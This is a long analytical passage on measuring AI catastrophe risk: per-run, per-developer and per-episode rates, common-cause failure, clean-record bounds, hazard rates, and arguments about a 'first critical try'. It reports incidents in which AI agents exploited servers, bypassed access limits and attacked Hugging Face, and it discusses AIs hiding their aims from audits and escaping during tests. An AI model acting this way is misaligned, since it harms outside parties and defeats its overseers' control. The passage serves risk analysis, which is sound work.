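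Counting runs treats both outcomes as equally informative. The count would have shown one model that stopped and one that didn't, although both were likely to continue. The reruns give a better idea of each model's tendencies, but they start mid-episode, after the model has made many of the choices that led it there.

### Seven runs with a shared cause

The formula for independent attempts would be misleading here because the seven runs had so much in common. They all took place in environments built by the same partner. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) concludes that the incidents were a problem in the evaluation supply chain and not "four independent model failures". The outlet had earlier described the summer's cases as three breaches at three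 labs with one vendor. If so, even developers aren't independent units.

The four runs of Opus 4.7 shared another cause. The fictional company in the exercise happened to have almost the same name as a real one, and the model made the same mistake each time. Repeating the test another hundred times might have produced many more harmful runs without revealing a new problem.

How much we can learn from the July search depends on what counts as an independent event. The table gives the rate in the 141,006 runs under three definitions of an event, each with a 95% confidence interval that treats the number of events as random.

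| What counts as one event | Events | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful run | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| An incident | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| The shared misconfiguration | 1 | 1 in 141,000 | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it counts the four Opus 4.7 runs as separate evidence. The last row goes too far in the other direction if the aim is to understand the models, because an open connection doesn't make a model attack anyone. The best denominator for that purpose would be the number of runs in which the internet was open by mistake.

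Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Someone counting alignment failures in the same six runs might therefore have found none in July and three in September.

### The October report

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some of them on US government websites. They fall into four categories:

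- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

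These cases don't change the count of four incidents and seven runs if the severity threshold stays the same. Anthropic says the new cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier ones. This is consistent with the September search, which ruled out only other cases that were at least as serious. With a lower threshold, there would be more than seven runs, but we can't calculate the total from the report's four categories because each can contain any number of runs.

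The rate of 1 in 23,500 also stays the same, because it describes a particular set of cybersecurity tests. Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so a rate that included them would need a denominator that also covered that use.

The October report weakens the interpretation that a single partner's misconfiguration fully explains the earlier incidents. Claude also took unintended actions during everyday work inside Anthropic, so at least some of the cause must lie elsewhere.

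### When a single decision can do irreversible harm

None of the runs was a critical attempt, because people could stop the models, warn those affected and change how they run tests. An episode is critical only if something the AI does in it causes harm that humanity can't recover from.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions and mainly care about its average behaviour over a long time. In such a situation, if the AI starts to behave badly, its developer can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This requires that AIs can't quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

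In his formal definition, ρ is the most that any single decision can change the expected value of the future, and *k* is the number of decisions the AI makes before its developer can train it on the results. The AI can do at most about ρ*k* of damage before retraining, and the stakes are low if this is small compared with everything people value.

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day and its developer needs ten days to retrain it, so it makes *k* = 10 million decisions before retraining. If the worst possible decision could destroy a billionth of everything people value, the AI could destroy at most 1% in that time. If the developer ran a hundred times as many copies, *k* would rise to a billion and the limit to 100%, even though no single decision would be more dangerous. So many decisions would go badly at once only if they had a common cause, which copies of a model can share.

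An episode can therefore be harmless on its own and still be part of a critical attempt. In the example with more copies, the critical attempt is everything the AI does in the ten days before anyone can correct it. An episode is critical by itself only if the decisions in it could do irrecoverable harm. One episode can contain many decisions. For example, the Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions.

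The distinction also affects which statistic a developer needs. When stakes are low, the average rate of bad behaviour is a reasonable guide, because the developer can correct failures as they appear. Christiano sets a target that the total loss over *T* decisions should grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Quadrupling the number of decisions would then only double the limit on total loss, so the limit on average loss per decision would fall. Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano relies on an informal argument.

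When a single decision could be catastrophic, the developer has to know the chance of even one failure, not just whether the average failure rate is falling. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this aggregate risk. Most of the behaviours they studied wouldn't be critical for humanity, though. A model that explains how to make chlorine gas could help someone commit a terrible crime, but people would survive to improve the next model.

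Each run in the 2026 incidents did limited damage, so ρ, one of Christiano's two quantities, was small. The incidents did badly on the other quantity. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and the earliest of the incidents it reported in July dated from April. Anthropic also found that neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. By contrast, AISI discovered its incident about three days after the behaviour began and contained it within roughly an hour.

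No one responded quickly in the January case, but people could recover because the model had done little harm. The same delay would be much more dangerous with a model that could copy itself widely or interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic has since added monitors that can stop a test while it is running, which should reduce *k* if they detect the behaviour.

One commenter on Christiano's post thinks existing techniques have largely solved alignment for low-stakes decisions, and notes that many risk scenarios now depend on a deceptive AI acting abruptly. If this is right, most of the remaining danger lies in the few episodes where an AI could do irreversible harm. But Christiano doesn't think that low stakes per decision guarantee safety. He argues that even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, AIs could cause a disaster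 if people couldn't understand the steps, because each one would look too minor to resist.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano describes how people might lose the ability to reverse course. He compares AIs to employees and imagines delegating the world's work to 100 billion of them. People could dismiss a few bad employees, but after delegating all that work they would have nobody else to do it, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop them. Each act of delegation might have been easy to undo at the time.

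## One risk carried through every unit: a worked comparison

We can compare the risk figures for all six units using one invented year. In this year, 5 developers carry out 20 training runs and release 40 models. People make 8,000 fine-tunes and start 10 million instances, which complete 10 billion episodes in total. We assume an even spread, with four runs per developer, two models per run and so on, and a 10% chance of catastrophe over the year.

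The third column of the table shows the result of assigning that 10% to each unit in turn, using the formula for independent units. The last column shows the total if every unit instead has a risk of one in a million.

| Unit | Number | Risk per unit if the total is 10% | Total if each unit carries one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5 | 2.1% | 0.0005% |
| Training run | 20 | 0.53% | 0.002% |
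| Released model | 40 | 0.26% | 0.004% |
| Fine-tune | 8,000 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |
| Instance | 10 million | 1 in 95 million | 99.995% |
| Episode | 10 billion | 1 in 95 billion | practically 100% |

If the units in each row are independent and equally risky, the figures in the third column all express the same yearly risk. Most people would find a 2.1% risk per developer alarming. The equivalent risk per episode, roughly 1 in 100 billion, is about a hundredth of what the US aviation standard allows per flight hour. In the last column, a one-in-a-million risk is negligible for a training run but makes disaster almost certain if it applies to every episode.

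The figures in the third column also differ in how people could estimate them. An expert can form an opinion about a 2.1% risk per developer, though there are only five developers to learn from. There are many episodes to learn from, but nobody has an intuition for a risk of 1 in 95 billion per episode. The harmful runs that Anthropic found in its 2026 search were about 1,400 times as common, at 1 in 69 million transcripts, and none was a catastrophe.

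### One flawed method and three totals

The table treats units as independent. This example drops the 10% total to show the effect of a common cause. It assumes that any method of aligning a model has a 10% chance of being flawed. A training run that uses a flawed method ends in catastrophe half the time, and a run that uses a sound one never does. Any single run then has a 5% risk, but the total risk over 20 runs depends on which runs share a method.

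| Who shares a method | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody: each run has its own | 64% |
| Each developer uses its own method for all four of its runs | 39% |
| All five developers use the same method | 10% |

In the middle row, a developer with a flawed method has a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe in four runs. After accounting for the chance that the method is flawed, each developer's overall risk is 9.4%. With five developers, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 39%. In the last row, a flawed method would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 20 runs, so the total risk is the chance that the method is flawed.

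Sharing a method also changes when the risk is highest. If each run has its own method, the twentieth run is as risky as the first. If all the runs share one method and take place one after another, each safe run is evidence that the method is sound. The risk then falls from 5% on the first run to 2.6% on the second, 1.4% on the third and 0.7% on the fourth. The first run is therefore the most dangerous, as the phrase "first critical try" suggests.

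Engineers often describe common causes with a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting its whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in industrial safety standards. The number can be hard to obtain. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often components fail together.

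Even good data on pairs of components would not determine how many fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a system with 30 components. For any two components, the link is equally strong in every model. Yet in the most stressed scenario, the average number of components that fail together at the first failure ranges from about 2 to 15 across the models.

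The same thing can happen with training runs. When all 20 runs share a method, a given pair has a 2.5% chance of both failing. Suppose instead that one event has a 2.43% chance of making every run fail, and each run also has a 2.63% chance of failing by itself. The risk per run is still 5%, and a given pair still has a 2.5% chance of both failing, but the chance that at least one run fails is 43% instead of 10%.

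Sharing a method lowers the total here because one failure is enough for disaster, but this doesn't mean that developers should all rely on the same safeguards. Common causes of failure raise the risk when disaster requires every safeguard to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques, each of which would be enough to prevent disaster and has a 10% chance of failing. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%. The same distinction between needing one failure and needing all of them applies to copies of a model attempting a takeover.

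Both effects can occur in the same year. The 10% chance that a method is flawed might be the chance that all of its safeguards fail. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. If a developer arrived at 10% by assuming its safeguards were more independent than they are, all three totals in the table would be too low.

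### How separate the five developers are

Which row is closest to reality depends on whether different companies make the same mistakes. The software engineers Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program. This time, AI agents using models from several companies wrote it in three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on the same million test cases.

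Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, the programs did not all fail together. A single program failed in 387 cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed in 131.

Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include shared training data and similar methods of training on human feedback.

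How often two models fail in the same way seems to depend more on how much they have in common than on which companies made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models. They estimated how different each pair was by how poorly the two models' written answers compressed together, after controlling for which characters the answers contained. They also measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, beyond what chance would produce. This excess agreement was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones.

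*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on which models and questions researchers compare, and on what they would expect from independent models. For example, the expected figure of 115 shared failures is calculated as if every test case were equally hard. If some cases are harder for everyone, programs will fail together more often than that, even if their makers have nothing in common.

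That objection matters for judging how alike the models are, but less for calculating total risk. If all five developers face the same obstacle to aligning a powerful model, that common cause will make their failures correlated even if they never share any research.

These studies make both the 64% and the 10% look too extreme, since companies share some faults but not others. They don't show where between them the right figure lies. A wrong forecast or a bug in a program is very different from an AI takeover, and four of the five developers might have found a safeguard that the fifth lacks.

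### What a clean record proves

Suppose the invented year ends without a catastrophe. People will want to know what that says about the risk. One standard answer is the highest per-unit risk at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence limit. For *n* independent units with no failures, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, so the sample of five developers needs the exact formula. The exact formula gives 45%, while the rule would give 60%.

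| Safe units | Highest per-unit risk consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 developers | 45% |
| 20 training runs | 14% |
| 40 released models | 7.2% |
| 8,000 fine-tunes | 0.037% |
| 10 million instances | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 billion episodes | 3 in 10 billion |

Ten billion safe episodes and five safe developers describe the same safe year, though the first sounds much more reassuring. In each row, the risk shown per unit compounds to 95% over the year. By this standard, one safe year rules out only a yearly risk above 95%.

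Showing that the yearly risk is at most 10% would take more than 28 safe years, whichever unit people count. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software. Showing by testing alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. Similarly, showing that the risk is at most 1 in 95 billion episodes would take about 285 billion safe episodes, which is again more than 28 years in the invented example.

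If every episode were an independent draw with the same risk, the limits for the larger units would follow from the last row. Each developer accounts for 2 billion episodes, so a risk of 3 in 10 billion per episode gives 45% per developer, as in the first row. Each model accounts for 250 million episodes, which gives 7.2%. But episodes of one model share the same weights, and all the episodes in one developer's systems depend on the same security and monitoring.

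Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for such groups. If each group has *m* trials and the correlation between trials in the same group is ρ, the number of trials should be divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 250 million episodes per model, a correlation of 0.0001 would make the 10 billion episodes count as about 400,000 independent ones. If all the episodes of a model always had the same outcome, the correlation would be 1 and the 10 billion would count as 40. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation, but a positive correlation always makes a clean record less informative.

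The record should also state what counted as a trial. If an expert tries a hundred ways to make a model misbehave, choosing each attempt in light of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the attempts depend on one another. Kaur also discusses a published test of Anthropic's older Claude 2 model, in which the model gave a more harmful answer than a fixed refusal to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt but reported results only by prompt. A reader can work out that 1.2% of the prompts led to such an answer, but not what share of the 1,640 answers were more harmful than the refusal.

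Future units must also resemble past ones. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 test prompts limits the rate of harmful answers to 0.57% for prompts of that kind. This limit applies to real use only if there is reason to think that real use resembles the test. Similarly, 10 billion safe episodes with models too weak to take over the world are very little evidence about how the first model that could do so would behave.

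A clean record can be much weaker evidence than the table suggests, or stronger, because the confidence limit leaves out assumptions about how a flaw works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every model has a flaw that appears only when the model has a real opportunity to seize power. If no model had such an opportunity during the year, the chance of a flaw is still 10% at the end of the year. If instead all the developers share a method, and a flawed method causes a catastrophe in half of all runs, five safe runs reduce the chance of a flaw from 10% to 0.35%.

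Software engineers have studied the same problem in nuclear plant protection systems, which might pass thousands of tests without a failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independent tests can make reliability assessments extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, a long test may fall entirely between two of them. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same researchers report that a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with some failures. One possible reason is that a few scattered failures suggest the tests weren't strongly correlated, which makes the successes stronger evidence of reliability.

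Records of extremely harmful events can also miss events that nobody has noticed yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no side effects to ask how carefully the researchers looked for them, and for how long. Similarly, if an AI secretly sabotaged the training of its successor, the year's record would show no extremely harmful event until somebody noticed the sabotage.

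### Counting months instead of attempts

Another way to combine all these dangers is to use time as the unit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this with a hazard rate, which is how likely catastrophe is per unit of time at a given moment, if it has not already happened.

Adding up the hazard rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard, so a steady 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 after a year. The probability of catastrophe for a cumulative hazard *H* is

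1 − *e*^(−*H*)

so the probability for the year is about 11%. In the other direction, the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or about 0.077 a month on average. The invented year's 10% corresponds to about 0.0088 a month.

Using a hazard rate avoids several problems with counting attempts, such as having to decide whether a fine-tune is a new model or whether a million copies are one agent. If five developers are independent, their hazards add, and each contributes about 0.0018 a month in the invented year. The total can also include common causes, because the hazard rate is conditional on what has happened so far. When developers share a method and do their runs in sequence, the hazard rate falls as the risk of each successive run falls.

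We can also count a clean record in years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate the highest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk has been constant, it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, because a much higher risk would have made surviving this long extraordinarily unlikely.

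People could make this calculation only if their ancestors had survived, so the record might be misleadingly good. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, the bias raised their strictest limit by a factor of at most about 1.2. It was severe only if humans always needed a long, nearly fixed time to become capable of science, which they find implausible. They add that the record gives no similar assurance about dangers our ancestors never faced, which would include advanced AI.

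The main weakness of a monthly average is its assumption that the rate is constant. In Gan's version of the 75% example, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 over the 18 months. A rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. If the rate stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%. The average of 0.077 is about 16 times too high for the beginning and 16 times too low for the end.

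Someone who relied on the average could therefore become much too confident. Suppose 15 of the 18 months have passed safely. At a constant hazard of 0.077 a month, the chance of catastrophe in the last three months would be 21%. In Gan's scenario it is about 65%, because three quarters of the cumulative hazard is still to come.

A monthly limit on risk can be misleading in a similar way. Gan considers a limit of 0.0492 a month, in a scenario where regulation may extend development to 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the limit throughout, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under Gan's safer policies is only 2% to 8%, because the hazard is far below the limit for most of the period. To guarantee a low total risk, a government would have to limit the cumulative hazard.

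Counting months also hides what causes the danger. Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how much stronger it is.

Suppose the developers in the invented year spread the same 20 runs over two years. If all the danger is step hazard, the total risk stays at 10% and the monthly rate halves. If all the danger is state hazard, the monthly rate stays the same and the total rises to 19%. A regulator who saw only the monthly rate might think that slowing down made development safer in the first case and did no harm in the second.

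Slowing development helps if people use the time well. In Gan's scenario, one month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of all later hazard. Rules that reserve most computing power for customers and safety work stretch development from 18 months to 30. If the research achieves nothing, that delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan stresses that the scenario's figures are judgements, not estimates.

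The length of the period matters too. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is a risk of about 0.0003 a month, roughly 1/250 of the average monthly risk in the 75% example. The two figures are still consistent if there is a one-in-three chance of going through those 18 dangerous months at some point this century, and no danger otherwise.

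Finally, a hazard rate requires a date for the catastrophe, which is hard to give if AIs gain power in many small steps, as the AI Futures Project expects. Observers who waited for a late sign of takeover could count months as safe when people had already lost control.

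## Where arguments change unit without saying so

The same yearly risk can be expressed as 2.1% per developer or 1 in 95 billion per episode. A writer who changes the unit partway through an argument without adjusting the risk can therefore reach almost any total. Both worried and hopeful writers do this, or come close to it. Some of these changes are justified, but only with a further premise, which the writer should state so that readers can dispute it.

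### The same risk for smaller pieces

Suppose an expert gives each of five developers an independent 2% risk, for a total of 9.6%. Another writer applies the 2% to each model instead and, because the five developers have 40 models in total, gets 55%. Spread evenly across those models, the expert's total would be only about 0.25% per model.

There seems to be no clear published example of this error from 2025 or 2026, perhaps because people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe usually give one figure for the whole world, which leaves nothing to multiply. The error is more likely in limits on risk. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the average risk is roughly 1% per company per month. If officials turned that into a monthly limit of 1% per model, a company running ten models could take a risk of nearly 10% a month.

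Keeping the figure is reasonable if the smaller units add to the old unit rather than divide it. The expert may have assumed that each developer would release only one model. If each releases eight, the total risk does rise. It reaches 55% only if every release is as dangerous as the one the expert had in mind and the releases fail independently. Independence is unlikely for models that share methods and staff.

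### Practice counted as the critical attempt

Hopeful reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book often answer the claim that humanity gets one try by arguing that it gets many. In the September 2025 review *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives the same argument in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

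The goal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) is an aligned superintelligence. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that work on weaker systems lets people learn from failures at related and probably easier goals. Harms agrees that this experience is valuable, but doesn't count it as another try at the goal itself.

Collier mentions that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that openly hostile behaviour had become vanishingly rare. She uses this to show that developers can correct faults in present models, and she doesn't expect the same techniques to work on much more capable ones. Neither reviewer counts billions of safe conversations as critical attempts survived, as an extreme version of the hopeful argument would.

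The repaired argument is that developers will make many recoverable attempts with systems increasingly close to the dangerous one, and that what they learn will carry over to it. This requires dangerous tendencies to appear in systems that are still too weak to take over.

Barak defends that premise by imagining a sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually along the sequence, so people would notice it well before superintelligence. For it to stay hidden, an early model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait several generations for one of them to act. It would also have to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

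Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to the book compares safety testing to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted as the real dictator of a country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up if he misbehaves, so his good conduct proves little. Barak thinks a better comparison would be a series of Bobs who do an intern's work, then manage teams, then perhaps run a real town and a real province. He would find it surprising if all of them seemed perfectly helpful until the day one became dictator of the world.

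A commenter on the review describes a case in which this would fail. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their aims above capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods have to work at Y. The deceptive AIs they catch may also be a poor guide to those they miss. The commenter still expects that researchers will probably get some chance to study AIs that hide their intentions. Barak's premise looks strongest if AIs can't reliably hide their aims until their capability is close to Y or above it.

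*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, distinguishes repeated attempts from critical ones. In the approach it describes, a developer fine-tunes a model and audits it in several ways. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back as far as necessary in the fine-tuning and tries again.

The essay assumes that if an early AGI is misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm, some known technique will probably reveal this in time. On that assumption, a failed round isn't critical. The essay explains that the assumption weakens with repetition, because each round favours models that can evade the audits. With excellent versions of all the proposed audits, a developer might repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three audits, even a handful of rounds could be too many. Anthropic expects the approach to start failing for systems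 substantially superhuman at reasoning, so a long run of successful rounds below that level wouldn't show that the next round was safe.

### A one-shot project with flawless parts

Yudkowsky's imaginary French official commits a fallacy of composition by inferring that a war is survivable because its skirmishes are. Some people who worry about AI risk make the opposite inference, that the parts must not fail because the whole must not.

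One example comes from an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said that controlling superintelligence would take a safety mechanism that will "never, ever have a single slip up", however capable AI becomes and whoever attacks it. He considers this as impossible as a perpetual motion machine because, he argues, complex software always has faults.

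Losing control of a superintelligence might well be irreversible, but most mistakes are not losses of control. A superintelligence that wanted to help people could underestimate the cost of a bridge, and they would find the money or build a smaller one. The corrected requirement is that it must never make an irreversible mistake that no other safeguard would stop. If it made a thousand mistakes a year and one in a million was of that kind, the risk would be about 0.1% a year. This is still a serious danger, especially if the system runs for centuries, but it is not the certain disaster that would follow if safety required making no mistakes at all.

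Yampolskiy has better support for demanding perfection when he discusses testing. Developers used to test a system before deciding whether to deploy it, but he argues that a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test. If so, the test is itself a critical attempt, and its containment has to work. This assumes the system is already able to take over, so the demand doesn't extend to tests of weaker models.

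A small change of wording can hide the difference. Harms quotes another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, who writes in his summary of the book that people get one chance to specify the values of "an AI system". The book's claim is about a superintelligence, while "an AI system" could be any model. Wildeford also compares the task to that of a college graduate who has to build a flawless nuclear reactor on the first try, but a reactor doesn't have to be flawless if its other safety systems can cope with its flaws.

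A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* asks for something that sounds similar. The commenter wants developers to show, before they build more capable models, that current ones almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete whole codebases or trigger psychosis in users. This request doesn't assume that any such failure is critical, only that developers who can't solve the easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones. Another commenter is sympathetic but warns against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because a falling rate can look like progress when the underlying problem remains.

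*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a forum post, separates the critical attempt from the work that precedes it. Engineers with good enough blueprints don't need to build a bridge a hundred times to know it is safe. Researchers could likewise try and reject many alignment methods before using one on a dangerous system. A rejected method does no harm, so the preparation can be full of errors as long as researchers find them in time. The main risk the post identifies is that somebody will build AGI before the blueprints are ready.

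### Anyone, or whoever is first

The same post later counts fewer developers. It predicts that companies which fall behind will instead try to understand AI better or campaign for limits on the leader, because trying to build AGI is "effectively fruitless once you know you won't be first".

This replaces the danger from anyone who builds AGI with the danger from one company. But a runner-up could still build a misaligned system after the leader had built an aligned one. The repaired argument is that if the first AGI could stop later projects, and its owner would use it to do so, companies that fall behind have little reason to continue.

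Writers disagree about whether the first system would end the race. Harms thinks extremely rapid capability growth might let the first AI seize everything, and takes this to be Yudkowsky's default guess. But Harms sees no reason why several AIs couldn't advance in parallel, and the book mentions a possible story with thousands of superhuman AIs. Someone who adds up the risks of six developers while assuming that the first AI seizes everything is counting attempts that would never happen.

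It can also be reasonable to generalize from one developer to all of them. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that it doesn't matter whether the United States, China or any particular company builds superintelligence, and he stated the premise this requires, that none of them knows how to control it. If he is right, they all share the same flaw, and a conclusion about the first developer also applies to the others.

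"Anyone" can also mean different people at different times. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence "with techniques like those available today". But he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply the claim in their book without that condition. With the condition, the claim doesn't cover a careful project that begins after decades of further research. To extend the claim to such a project, they would need to argue that better techniques won't arrive in time or wouldn't help.

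The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another review, makes a milder change in the opposite direction. It introduces the book's thesis as a claim about what OpenAI and other major AI companies are trying to build now. This is accurate but incomplete. These companies are the most likely builders, but the book's claim also covers groups that don't exist yet. Readers who knew only the review's version might think that restraining those companies would be enough.

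### What a recoverable incident can prove

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did limited immediate damage, and that many people called it a "warning shot". That is a good name for a failure that people survive and can learn from.

Other descriptions are easier to mistake for reports of a failed critical attempt. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, Newport quotes an Associated Press article that called the attack a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long warned of an existential threat. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) lists this and later events, including Google's announcement that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. Millar's title is fair if the challenge was to keep AI agents within the limits of their tests, but not if it was the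 first critical try, because failing that would have killed everyone.

Yampolskiy said the Hugging Face attack confirmed a prediction he published in 2012 that AIs would escape from confinement. The attack does support that prediction, but it supports the existential warning only if it is also evidence about systems that could do irreversible harm. The repaired argument is that agents ignored their limits, their developer failed to notice for months, and the same could happen with a system that people can't stop.

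Using recoverable failures as evidence about the critical attempt assumes that people's response to those failures predicts how well they will prepare for that attempt. A commenter on Barak's review accepts this assumption and thinks the signs are bad, because failures are already growing and developers patch them one at a time without dealing with the cause. If developers instead made a lasting improvement after each incident, a series of incidents could be evidence of falling risk.

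Hopeful writers can draw too much from the same events. It would be an error to argue that recovering from these incidents proves that no later one will be critical, though there seems to be no clear published example of that argument. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, make a more moderate claim. They think the incidents support their view that AI progress is continuous, because the agents were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their traces when their behaviour became public.

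A visible incident gives even the moderate claim only limited support if both sides expected clumsy failures at this stage. Suppose we consider two views equally likely. On the first, dangerous behaviour will always become visible in time. On the second, later AIs will hide it until it is too late. Present agents are bad at hiding on either view, so a visible incident might have a 90% chance of happening on the first and 80% on the second. Seeing one should then raise our confidence in the first view from 50% to only 53%. Learning whether more capable agents are harder to catch would tell us more, because the two views imply different answers.

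Known incidents also involve only agents that people caught, so they can make AIs look worse at hiding than they are. The hopeful argument is sounder if developers have searched with methods that would have found even agents that are good at hiding.

### What to state beside a count

Readers could catch most of these changes if authors stated the unit, what counts as failure, the time period, and how much the units depend on one another. Well-known estimates usually leave some of this out.

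*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes one by Shlegeris. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a lecture that is the source of a third estimate, Christiano's, and also attributes Shlegeris's estimate to Christiano. The last row gives the figure that the host of The Great Simplification put to Yampolskiy.

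| Estimate | Unit or condition | Failure meant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% | Not stated | AI causes human extinction | The next decade |
| Shlegeris: maybe 20% | Not stated | AI misalignment prevents you from living normally | One year |
| Christiano: about a coin flip | Developing AI as quickly and easily as possible | AI takeover | Not stated |
| Yampolskiy: over 99% | Building general superintelligence | Human extinction | Not stated |

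The percentages alone are not enough to rank these people by how worried they are. Shlegeris's estimate covers death and enslavement, but also collateral damage from events such as major wars or the release of biological weapons. Humanity could recover from some of these, so an unknown part of the 20% covers outcomes other than a failed critical attempt. Christiano's estimate applies only to the fastest path of development, and the overall risk depends on how likely that path is.

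Yampolskiy explained that his figure expresses the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the nines don't correspond to any property of a model. It isn't an ordinary probability, so it doesn't belong in a formula for repeated attempts. But when Fridman asks him in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation, Yampolskiy first asks about the timeframe.

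The unit may also be a whole plan rather than a developer or a model. *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues for a double-digit chance that a plan in which everyone races to build superintelligence would bring the world to ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that the book argues for much more than a 10% chance. The probability, whatever its value, applies to the whole plan, so multiplying it by the number of companies in the race would count the same danger several times.

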